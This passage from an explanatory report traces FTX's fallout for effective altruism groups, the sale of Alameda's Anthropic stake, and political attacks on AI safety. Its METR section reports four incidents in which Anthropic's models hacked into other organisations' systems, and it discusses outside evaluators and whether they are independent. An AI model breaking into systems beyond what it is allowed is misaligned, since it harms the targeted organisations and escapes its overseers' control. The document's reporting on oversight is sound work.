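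Effective Ventures' projects have been separating from it to become independent organisations. 80,000 Hours completed its separation in May 2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). It now consists of a non-profit company, which runs the website, podcast, job board and advice service, and a registered charity, which handles donations. Giving What We Can told its members that independence would let it serve them better and that its mission would not change. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) describes a 2024 grant of $460,000 towards the Centre's departure from Effective Ventures' British charity, alongside another grant to the American charity. In February 2026 the British charity still existed and expected to wind down "in 2026 or beyond", Civil Society reported.

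The organisations are legally separate, so a lawsuit against 80,000 Hours would not put Giving What We Can's money at risk. Most of the personal and financial ties remain. Weldon, by then chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism, sits on both of 80,000 Hours' new boards, and another founding board member worked at Open Philanthropy. Reporters could link these organisations through a shared charity number in 2022, and can now link them through their boards and their main funder.

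### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) gives several reasons for the change and does not mention FTX. The organisation had begun as the staff of a single foundation, Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures, and now worked with many donors. People often confused it with better-known organisations. "Open" had also referred to an unusual degree of transparency, such as publishing notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, which the organisation had found impractical as it grew.

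The claim that FTX prompted Coefficient Giving's change of name is therefore an inference, and the timing counts against it, since an organisation trying to escape the scandal would have gained most by changing its name in 2023. There is clearer evidence of a turn towards other donors. A fund against lead poisoning had brought in a dozen partners in 2024, and *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) described a major change of direction eight months before the new name. By the time the name changed, the organisation had directed more than $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

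In Vox's *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), the interviewer asked Berger what problem the old setup had failed to solve. He replied, "There's not a problem that it's trying to solve." The interviewer still described the funder as "inescapably associated with" effective altruism.

Coefficient Giving may still have preferred a name with no history because it wanted to advise partners from outside the effective altruism community. Tuna said in an interview in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) that most of the funder's partners were not part of that community. But Coefficient Giving was open about its support for the movement, telling readers of the EA Forum that one of its new funds "will support EA work" and that the team responsible had not changed.

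The new website may make the money a little harder to trace, because each fund now features its own selection of grants instead of sharing a central database.

In 2026 other people still used the old name to explain who the funder was. Civil Society wrote "formerly known as Open Philanthropy", and GiveWell, one of the funder's closest partners, used nearly the same words. BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa’s institutions should be ready for it* called it the organisation "many of us still think of as open philanthropy". GiveWell was clearly not trying to expose the funder, since writers do this for a year or two after any change of name. The practice shows only that the new name had not yet distanced the funder from its past. Critics have followed the change too, and InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, records it in its profile of the funder.

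### Dropping the label

Other changes removed the words "effective altruism" without any announcement. In March 2024 Open Philanthropy had a programme called "Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing)", which funded groups that raise money for effective charities. A fund doing much the same work is now called Effective Giving & Careers. The new name describes the work more clearly to people unfamiliar with it, so outsiders cannot tell how much the scandal influenced the change.

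80,000 Hours kept its name but decided in the spring of 2025 to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) go well. In the post about its new boards, it said it had recently "sharpened" its focus without changing its mission.

It explained the decision by saying that such systems might arrive within a few years. The organisation had ranked AI among the most pressing problems since long before FTX existed, and by 2025 many people with no link to the movement were making similar forecasts, so FTX is a poor explanation for the decision. The change has still weakened its association with effective altruism, because a student who finds the site today sees an organisation about AI and careers before learning anything about the movement.

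Individual members had moved faster than the organisations. Many of those who answered Rethink's survey in late 2023 had already dropped the name "EA".

### Did distancing work?

Nobody has compared organisations that distanced themselves with similar ones that did not, so whether distancing helped has to be judged partly from theory. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 100 charities are careless. If all 100 condemn the fraud, an observer still puts the chance that any given charity is careless at 20%, because the careful and careless ones have all said the same thing.

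Suppose 100 charities, 80 careful and 20 careless, all took a fraudster's money, and 60% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones give it back. That makes 48 careful charities and 4 careless ones, so the chance that a charity which repaid is careless drops from 20% to about 8%. Among those that kept the money, it rises to 33%. Returning the money can therefore help the reputation of charities that do it and hurt the reputation of those that can't afford to. An observer who judged ARC and Lightcone this way would have mistaken a difference in their finances for a difference in their ethics, since only ARC still had its grant to return.

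The same caution applies to other expensive acts. Effective Ventures repaid everything it had received from FTX in 2022, but it was facing a creditor with a strong claim. It gave up the abbey after the main funder had withdrawn support. Both decisions cost millions, but a charity with no concern for its reputation might well have made them too. The break-up of Effective Ventures is better evidence of a change of mind, because the settlement had already ended the dispute with the FTX estate and nobody was forcing the projects to separate.

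In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote that Open Philanthropy "never received any donations from FTX" or from anyone who worked at the Future Fund. He added that Holden Karnofsky had warned against the reckless side of effective altruism shortly before the collapse. Nobody seems to have contradicted the first claim. The second is also accurate, but it omits that Karnofsky had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried himself in 2018, which is easy to discover elsewhere.

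Broad denials fare worse. The statement "Effective altruism is not about a single individual" is true, but it was unconvincing from an organisation that had employed that individual. Readers who discover such an omission for themselves have a second reason for distrust. Anthropic, whose leaders say they are not part of the movement, has had a similar difficulty with reporters who know its founders' friends and relatives.

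On this evidence, distancing protected organisations from legal claims much better than from being associated with FTX. The settlement and the break-up dealt with the legal claims. The association remained despite a new board, a new name and the sale of a house, at least among people who already knew the history.

### Defend the name or leave it?

The Centre for Effective Altruism has kept its name and is hiring people to defend it. One argument for keeping the name is that a group that denies belonging to the movement, but still takes its money, hires from its conferences and uses its reasoning, is misleading people about something they may reasonably want to know. Dropping the label could also do more harm than keeping it, because a reporter who uncovers the link will present it as a secret.

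Another argument against dropping the effective altruist label is that it hurts the groups that keep it. Suppose ten groups use the label and two are badly run. If four of the good ones drop it, two of the remaining six are badly run, so the label deserves a worse reputation even though no group has changed. Each departure also leaves fewer people to answer critics. Peter Singer has kept defending the movement in the press, at little risk to himself. But a young policy researcher who needs meetings with officials of both parties has more to lose, and it seems unfair to ask her to keep the label out of loyalty.

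AI safety has reasons to stand apart from effective altruism even without the embarrassment of FTX. People can worry about AI without sharing the movement's other views, and presenting the field as a branch of effective altruism puts some of them off. It also exposes the field to blame for scandals in which it had no part. Other fields, such as aviation safety, manage without a shared philosophy on matters like charity.

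That argument holds for the ideas, but the funding is harder to separate. In 2024 Berger named the Center for AI Safety as an Open Philanthropy grantee and said other grantees had contributed to the British AI summit and the American executive order on AI. He acknowledged that some people suspected his organisation of undue influence over the debate, called their questions healthy and said he wanted more funders to enter the field. Until more do, an AI safety group can truthfully say that it is not part of effective altruism, but it would be wise to name its main funder when it says so.

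## What did FTX's stake mean for Anthropic?

Anthropic got $500 million from Bankman-Fried's companies, far more than all the AI safety charities combined, and never had to return it. It had issued shares in exchange, whereas the charities had accepted gifts that left FTX's creditors with nothing to sell. The FTX estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion, roughly 19 times what it had collected from non-profits by that spring. The shares would have been worth more than $43 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day on the stock market, in November 2026.

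### The purchase

The buyer was Alameda, a trading firm 90% owned by Bankman-Fried. Dagens PS's *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder*, citing the Financial Times, puts Alameda's share of Anthropic at nearly 14% and Anthropic's total value at about $4 billion. Minfin's *FTX продала акции Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026) gives a more exact share of 13.56%. Many other reports give about 8%, which was Alameda's share two years later, after Anthropic had diluted it by issuing new shares to other investors.

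Sources disagree about the date of the investment. HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* dates it to late 2021, while Semafor's *FTX’s big AI bet could help bail out customers* dates it to the spring of 2022. Anthropic announced the funding round at the end of April 2022 and named Bankman-Fried as its lead investor. Minfin spreads the investment across 2021 and 2022, which would be consistent with Alameda committing the money some months before the announcement. Both dates fall within the period of the fraud, which prosecutors said began in 2019.

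FTX's $500 million was about 70% of everything Anthropic had raised by the end of 2022. The company had no product on the market then and needed the money to pay for computing. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, and FTX's contribution was about 0.35% of that.

### Shares without a vote

A share usually gives its owner part of a company's value and a vote on who sits on its board. Bankman-Fried's shares carried no vote, and he did not get a board seat.

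Dario Amodei explained in a 2023 podcast interview why he accepted Bankman-Fried's money but gave him no voting rights. He said he had met Bankman-Fried only a few times and found him enthusiastic about AI and worried about its safety, but had heard enough about what he was like to work with to want to keep him at a distance. Amodei added that Bankman-Fried's conduct was far worse than he had imagined.

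Amodei gave this account after the collapse, but Anthropic had agreed the terms before it, so hindsight cannot have shaped them. The terms are still weak evidence that he distrusted Bankman-Fried in particular, because Anthropic has been reluctant to give any investor much control. Google and Amazon also hold non-voting shares, as the blogger thezvi explains in a close reading of the company's stock market prospectus. The public can buy voting shares, but the founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

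If Amodei did have doubts about Bankman-Fried, he was in much the same position as Karnofsky. Both had heard worrying things about Bankman-Fried's character, and there is no sign that either knew of the theft. Withholding voting rights protected Anthropic from a difficult shareholder but not from taking stolen money, since a thief would have accepted those terms as readily as a careful buyer. Amodei could have asked for evidence that the $500 million was Alameda's own, though Alameda might well have lied.

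The terms proved useful in November 2022, when some effective altruists wondered whether FTX's liquidators would end up controlling an AI company. The shares carried no votes, so the liquidators could do little with them except sell them. One person discussing the question at the time guessed that the estate would find it very hard to recover anything close to what Alameda had paid.

### How the estate sold the stake

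Semafor reported that by June 2023 the estate's bankers at Perella Weinberg were quietly offering the shares to investors and discussing whether to hold some back in case AI companies became more valuable. An earlier sale gave them reason to hesitate. In March the estate had received $96 million for the right to buy 800 million tokens of an obscure cryptocurrency. The tokens began trading two months later, and by June that right would have been worth $730 million.

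The estate kept its Anthropic shares until 2024. That February, it asked the bankruptcy court for permission to sell the shares, which Axios (2024) called the "crown jewel" of FTX's remains. Some customers had objected that the shares were theirs because Alameda had bought them with customer deposits.

That was a serious argument, because American law sometimes lets the victim of a theft claim whatever the thief bought with the money, including any rise in its value. But when a thief has mixed the deposits of millions of people, it is hard to show whose money paid for what, and bankruptcy courts are reluctant to let some victims take the best asset ahead of the others. The customers and the estate reached an agreement, and the judge approved the sale later that month. By then Alameda's holding was down to 7.84% of the company, according to court documents cited in Rajesh's *Anthropic envisage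 une liste de fonds souverains*.

The estate sold in two stages. iProUP's *FTX vendió su participación en Anthropic para pagar deudas* gives the numbers:

| Sale | Shares | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| First, agreed in March 2024 | 29.47 million | $884.1 million |
| Second, by June 2024 | About 15 million | $452 million |
| Total | 44.54 million | About $1.34 billion |

Both sales work out at $30 a share. Alameda had paid a little over $11, so the estate received about 2.7 times the cost, a profit of $836 million.

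The largest buyer was ATIC Third International, an investment company tied to the government of Abu Dhabi. It bought 16 million shares for nearly $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job, bought nearly $100 million worth, and funds managed by Fidelity bought about $44 million worth. Anthropic seems to have had some say in who could buy. Rajesh cites a CNBC report that the company had privately ruled out Saudi Arabia.

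### The missed gain

Anthropic sold shares to its first public investors at $83 each, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares, which made it the largest stock market listing on record.

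In September Anthropic had split each of its shares into ten, so the 44.54 million FTX sold would have become 445.4 million. The table multiplies that number by the split-adjusted price at each stage. The prices from 2025 until May 2026 come from Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*.

| Date | Price per share | Value of FTX's former stake |
|---|---|---|
| Alameda's purchase | $1.12 | $0.5 billion |
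| The estate's sales, 2024 | $3.00 | $1.3 billion |
| Funding round, March 2025 | $5.61 | $2.5 billion |
| Funding round, September 2025 | $14.10 | $6.3 billion |
| Funding round, February 2026 | $25.91 | $11.5 billion |
| Funding round, May 2026 | $58.90 | $26.2 billion |
| Offer price, November 2026 | $83.00 | $37.0 billion |
| Close on 19 November 2026 | $97.17 | $43.3 billion |

Press estimates for the same shares run from $25 billion to nearly $50 billion. The lowest estimate assumed that large investors would negotiate the company's valuation down to about $1 trillion, and the highest used the price of the first trade on the exchange. HeadTopics' figure of $35 billion comes from a forecast made a few days before the listing.

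Nobody could have sold the whole stake at these prices. Early investors usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell, and selling 445 million shares at once would have pushed the price down. Dilution from later funding rounds had reduced the stake to about 2.5% of the company but left the number of shares unchanged, so Minfin is mistaken to raise it as another objection.

The FTX estate's decision to sell its entire Anthropic stake in 2024 was reasonable at the time, though it looks terrible now. A bankruptcy estate exists to pay people who have already waited too long, and it should not bet their money on a young company in a crowded market. People who knew Anthropic far better also sold early. In April 2026 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Holden Karnofsky sold some of their shares at $25.91, according to Protos, and seven months later the offer price was more than three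 times as high.

A better criticism is that the estate could have afforded to keep part of the stake. The plan the court approved in October 2024 provided for payments of $14.7 billion to $16.5 billion and promised most customers at least 118% of their claims, Minfin reports. The Anthropic money was only 8% or 9% of those payments. If the estate had kept half the shares, customers would probably still have received more than 100% of their claims, and the shares it kept would have been worth over $21 billion on the first day of trading.

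Whether the customers would have received the extra money is less clear. The court had fixed their claims in dollars at November 2022 prices. In a bankruptcy, anything left after creditors are paid their claims and interest normally goes to the company's owners. The gain went instead to the buyers of the estate's shares. If ATIC kept its shares, they were worth about $15.5 billion at the end of the first day.

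### Why the profit was no defence

Bankman-Fried has used the shares' rise to support his old argument that FTX only needed more time. Dagens PS notes that in March 2026 he complained on X that the lawyer who had put FTX into bankruptcy called Anthropic worthless and then sold the stake for $1.3 billion. That month, his father told CNN that Alameda had borrowed the money from FTX.

The prices above show roughly how long he would have needed. FTX was about $8 billion short in November 2022, and the Anthropic shares had cost a sixteenth of that. They would not have covered the shortfall on their own until the price passed about $18, sometime between September 2025 and February 2026. FTX also owned cryptocurrencies that recovered sooner, so selling everything might have closed the gap earlier. But FTX had promised customers that they could withdraw their money at any time, and they asked for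 it in November 2022.

Bankman-Fried would still have been guilty if the stake's value had risen much faster. Judge Kaplan compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins. Suppose a man steals $500 and bets it on a one in ten chance of winning $10,000. If he loses, the owner is out $500. If he wins, he can return the $500 and keep $9,500. Either way he stole the money, and he put all of the risk on an owner who never agreed to the bet while meaning to keep the winnings himself.

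FTX's customers bore the risk of the investment in Anthropic, but Alameda would have kept any profit. In June 2026 the appeals court ruled that Bankman-Fried had defrauded the customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, even if he believed he could return it.

Alameda also made many other investments, and people talk about Anthropic because it did so well. Judging Bankman-Fried's skill by that one purchase ignores the rest. John Ray, who ran the bankruptcy, told a reporter in an article carried by HeadTopics that Bankman-Fried "conveniently skips over" having gambled with customers' money.

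### Is Anthropic part of effective altruism?

When *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in 2025, she said that she was not an expert on it and did not identify with the label, which she thought was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but the movement was not a theme of the organisation. Amodei sounded warmer in a later interview, where she compared the relationship to that of people who share parts of a political ideology but have no political affiliation.

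Anthropic's ties to effective altruism are unusually well documented. Daniela Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, used to lead Open Philanthropy. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy. The company did not announce the appointment, which Fortune (2025) reported after he updated his LinkedIn profile. Dario Amodei and Askell were among the first hundred people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell used to be married to William MacAskill. According to KSL, Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls a car journey he and Dario Amodei took as doctoral students, when they discussed how to work out which charities could do the most good.

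The movement's donors also helped to pay for Anthropic's start, since Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors as well as Bankman-Fried.

People from the movement gained a formal role in running Anthropic in 2023, when the company set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano of ARC and Zachary Robinson, who was then running Effective Ventures' American charity and negotiating with the FTX estate.

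Employees' giving also has some effect on control. According to thezvi, Anthropic issues a special class of shares that lets staff vote on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to how much stock they have pledged to charity. Staff can choose any charity, so this does not favour effective altruism as such. But UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch interviews suggesting that much of the money will go to organisations linked to the movement and to AI safety research.

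Critics inside the movement found Daniela Amodei's answer in *Wired* evasive. It gave the impression that she had barely come across effective altruism, although she was married to one of the people who built it. Some of them already had other complaints about Anthropic's candour, including that it had quietly weakened earlier safety promises, so they were inclined to take her answer badly.

The main defence is that personal ties do not make a company part of a movement, and that a wife does not necessarily share her husband's affiliation. Anthropic sells software to thousands of businesses, and only a tiny share of its employees are known to have signed the pledge. Similarly, a company whose founders all met at the same church is not a religious organisation if it hires and sells to people of any faith and does not ask its staff to pray.

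That is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic is an effective altruist company, but it does not address the complaint about candour. Amodei could have said that her husband helped found the movement, that several of her colleagues give through it and that the company makes its own decisions. All of that was already public, and no reporter could have used it to catch her out later. Her comparison with a political ideology came closer to such an answer, and some people who had disliked her first answer thought the comparison was fair.

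FTX's influence on her first answer is harder to judge. One participant in the argument thought that Anthropic was plainly managing its reputation after the scandal, and found this understandable. That is plausible, since Anthropic would not want to be associated with Bankman-Fried, its most famous early investor. But by 2025 many people in the technology industry also blamed effective altruism for the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman from OpenAI, and some Republicans were hostile to anything connected with AI safety. Anthropic sold to businesses and the government, so it would have had reason to avoid the effective altruism label even without the fraud at FTX.

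Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's aims without the movement's vocabulary. The phrase "Company Purpose", which means developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, appears 42 times in 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The columnist did not think investors should take this purpose on trust. By contrast, thezvi complained that Anthropic wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down the danger of its own work.

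### Did the tie hurt the company?

Anthropic continued to attract investors after FTX collapsed. By June 2023, seven months after the bankruptcy, it had raised $750 million over several months at a valuation of $4.6 billion, and Semafor reported that investors wanted more shares in companies like it than they could get. In September, a week before Bankman-Fried's trial began, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion.

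If the $4.6 billion valuation included the new money, as such figures usually do, the existing shares were worth about $3.9 billion, roughly what they had been worth when Alameda bought in. The release of ChatGPT in between might have been expected to raise their value. The scandal and the knowledge that the estate was waiting to sell a large block of shares could both have held the price down. But the prices of technology companies in general had fallen sharply since early 2022, which may be enough to explain the lack of a rise. Any discount was gone by March 2024, when buyers paid the estate $30 a share for stock that had cost Alameda $11 a share.

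There is even less sign that FTX's stake put customers off, though there is no earlier period for comparison because Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that revenue grew from $41 million that year to $4.59 billion in 2025. In the year to September 2026, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to over 11,900, and these customers included more than half of the 500 largest American companies. A few firms may have gone elsewhere because of FTX, and growth this fast would hide their absence. But a business choosing a tool for its programmers can test how well it works, and has little reason to care who bought the supplier's shares in 2022.

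Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test because shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk that the company knew about and left out. This gives companies a strong motive to admit weaknesses, so they list even remote risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic devoted about 94 pages to risks, including human extinction. She also highlights a warning about Dario Amodei's reputation.

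Anthropic told investors to expect "significant reputational harm", which Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) connects to the company's more recent disputes with the American government. The article's account of the warning does not mention FTX or effective altruism. FTX was no longer a shareholder whose stake Anthropic had to disclose, because the FTX estate had sold its last shares more than two years earlier.

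Investors deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares could draw on four years of news stories about Bankman-Fried. They ordered about six times as many shares as the company was offering, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook told The National.

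## How has FTX been used in political fights over AI?

In October 2023, while Bankman-Fried was on trial, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists to work in Congress. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices and government departments and pays their salaries. Some of the fellows worked on AI for lawmakers who were deciding how to regulate it.

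Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to the risk of extinction and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also suspected that licensing the most powerful models would benefit the companies already making them. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It had reportedly given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, as Scribner notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026), and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president.

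Moskovitz's money, not FTX's, paid for the fellows, and the programme would have raised the same questions if Bankman-Fried had run an honest exchange. But Bankman-Fried had been one of the largest political donors of the 2022 elections, and prosecutors said he had used customers' deposits to fund his donations. This gave people in Washington a recent reason to be suspicious of a rich effective altruist who took an interest in their work.

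The complaint about fellows came back two years later. The Washington Examiner's *effective altruism* page lists a November 2025 story about how a non-profit linked to the movement had placed fellows in "key government offices", and another from eight days later about a fellowship for journalists.

### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity.

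Many investors and commentators concluded, on little evidence, that effective altruists had nearly destroyed a valuable company because they were afraid of its product. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review Altman's dismissal found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board.

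FTX came up in the argument mainly as a comparison, since this was the second time in about a year that people connected with the movement had been at the centre of a corporate disaster. McCauley had a more direct link to FTX, because the charity she helped govern had taken its money. But that was irrelevant to whether Altman had been honest with his board.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

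The attacks became official policy, or close to it, under President Trump. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A company captures regulation when it gets the government to write rules that hurt its competitors more than itself.

Clark had written an essay describing AI as "grown" more than made, and not fully understood by the people growing it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Clark and Dario Amodei were sincere and that the two sides really disagreed about the technology.

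Sacks also calls the organisations linked to effective altruism that want stricter AI rules the "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Futrelle, he has argued against the movement for several years and believes its final aim is "Global AI Governance", which he considers a power grab by bureaucrats and international institutions. Other writers on the right took up the theme, including the Breitbart columnist John Nolte, who in May 2026 called the movement's "sinister globalist goal" the real existential risk of AI.

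These attacks on Anthropic mix two different accusations. One is that its warnings are a trick to hurt competitors, which implies that its leaders do not believe what they say. The other is that its leaders are fanatics who want to hand AI over to a world government, which implies that they believe it too strongly. Each could be true of different people in the company, but evidence for one is usually evidence against the other. Bankman-Fried is a convenient example for both, since he sounded like a cynic in his messages to Vox, while Caroline Ellison's testimony made him sound like a true believer.

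### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on the American military's use of Claude. They barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that could operate without human intervention. The Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, wanted no such limits in its contract.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied on X on 27 February, accusing Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission" and mocking its terms as "defective altruism". In the same statement, he announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with both the Pentagon and military contractors.

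No other government decision has been tied so openly to effective altruism. But the reason Hegseth gave, that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy, had nothing to do with philosophy. He would probably have been just as angry if a company with no ties to the movement had refused the same terms. He used the movement's name to make the refusal sound like preaching, and did not mention FTX or Bankman-Fried.

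### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The next political fight over AI began with warnings from inside the industry. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said in a post that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The post received more than 100 million views, according to AFP. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Shares in chipmakers and other companies that depend on data centre construction fell the following Monday.

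Trump responded that day by calling the danger of AI a hoax. He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against the industry and said it pleased only China. The Department of War then posted a picture of him with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". On 15 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". The department posted a clip of the interview and called effective altruism dangerous in the caption.

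*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration's posts as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Business allies joined in, including Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, who compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism (Yáñez-Richards, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, 2026).

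Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then circulated inside the White House. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo also covered abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. A section headed "The Anthropic knot" described the family ties between the Amodeis and Karnofsky.

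The adviser included Bankman-Fried in the memo but did not connect him to any of these complaints. The memo was written to make the movement look as bad as possible, so the adviser would probably have said more about the fraud if it had been the reason for the hostility.

Personal and partisan dislike may have mattered as much as philosophy. Curi and Caputo's sources described a view in the White House that Anthropic was full of Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians". Months earlier, when some Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, officials advised against it because they thought Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

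### The METR controversy

In his September essay, Amodei also proposed that AI companies take in "embedded evaluators", outside testers with almost the same access as employees, who would check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic had just arranged a first attempt with METR, which does not take payment for such work. METR was to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems.

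Two days after the essay, Kevin Bass, who writes a newsletter on Substack, published a long post on X calling for Congress to investigate. It drew nearly 5 million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* sets out his argument, which describes a circle:

1. Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and his shares became very valuable.
2. That wealth helps to fund his foundation, Good Ventures, and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.
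3. They support METR, which checks whether Anthropic's models are safe.
4. METR's favourable reviews help Anthropic, so the shares rise further.

Bass also argued that Anthropic benefits from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to cover AI. In his view, the resulting alarming stories make the company look more important.

Several readers said the post gave them "SBF flashbacks". Much of Alameda's wealth had been in FTX's own token, so the two companies depended on each other even though they looked separate. Protos developed the comparison, pointing to a valuable company surrounded by little-known investment vehicles, lobbyists and charities, but noted that nobody was accusing Amodei of stealing customers' deposits. Protos had not checked Bass's claims.

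Some of the links are well established, and others are guesses about motives.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna bought Anthropic shares and moved them to a non-profit | Forbes reported the transfer, and Moskovitz confirms that a foundation holds the shares |
| Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving support METR | Protos reports the support but gives no amounts |
| Coefficient Giving funds Tarbell | Two grants totalling $3.7 million; Tarbell says Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 |
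| METR's leaders have personal ties to Anthropic's | Paul Christiano, who hired METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, once shared a house with Amodei |
| METR gives Anthropic good reviews because of its donors | No evidence beyond the ties themselves |
| Tarbell promotes fear of AI to raise the value of the shares | No evidence; Tarbell says donors do not control its reporting |

Opponents soon found a direct link to FTX as well. Protos later reported that Bankman-Fried had funded METR's predecessor. The money was a $1.25 million grant to ARC. ARC returned it in 2024, so it could hardly have influenced METR's view of Anthropic in 2026.

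### How good were the replies?

Moskovitz answered that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. One commenter was not persuaded and pointed to Karnofsky's ties to both Coefficient Giving and Anthropic.

Moskovitz's reply addresses the suggestion that he was enriching himself, but a foundation can also have a conflict of interest. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, or about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. If a damaging report by METR cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the non-profit holding the shares would lose up to $770 million on paper. That is more than ten times the $71 million in new commitments that METR announced in August for the previous six months. Berger is also correct about who legally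 owns the shares, but that does not address the common donors.

Those donors were funding AI safety before Anthropic existed, and they may care more about preventing a catastrophe than about the value of their shares. A funder that believes AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to want honest tests, but it also has a reason to believe the best of a company it helped start.

METR's defence is its funding policy. According to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*, it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees. The ban on employees' gifts matters because Anthropic's staff have promised so much to charity. METR does accept free use of the companies' models for testing, and could hardly work without it. Its donors also include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, so it does not rely only on people from the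 effective altruism movement, though how independent of them it is depends on how much each donor gives.

METR's reports are more useful evidence than its friendships or its policy. In May 2026, four months before Bass's post, METR (2026) published a critical review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff to argue that AI was not yet close to automating its research. METR thought the survey showed little, partly because it was small and the questions were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and recommended changes.

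An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would not have published that. But METR could still be too lenient about larger questions, and its overall verdicts have been reassuring. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi sums up another of METR's assessments as questioning the company's method while affirming that the risk was low. To test for bias, outsiders could have a group with different donors examine the same models, then compare the results.

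David Sacks told Amodei to "stop pretending METR is independent". He has a point if independence means having no friends or funders in common, because the field is too small to avoid such ties. But FTX adds nothing to this criticism. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) attacks METR at length over Barnes's college years, staff from Oxford and Karnofsky's marriage, but never mentions Bankman-Fried.

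### Critics on the left

Left-wing critics of effective altruism cite FTX far more than the administration does. A writer in The New Republic argued in the autumn of 2026 that the movement gives the very rich a moral excuse for getting richer. In the writer's view, if a fortune can one day save millions of lives, almost any way of making it starts to look acceptable, and so does keeping it for now. The writer's main example is Bankman-Fried, particularly his messages to Vox after the collapse.

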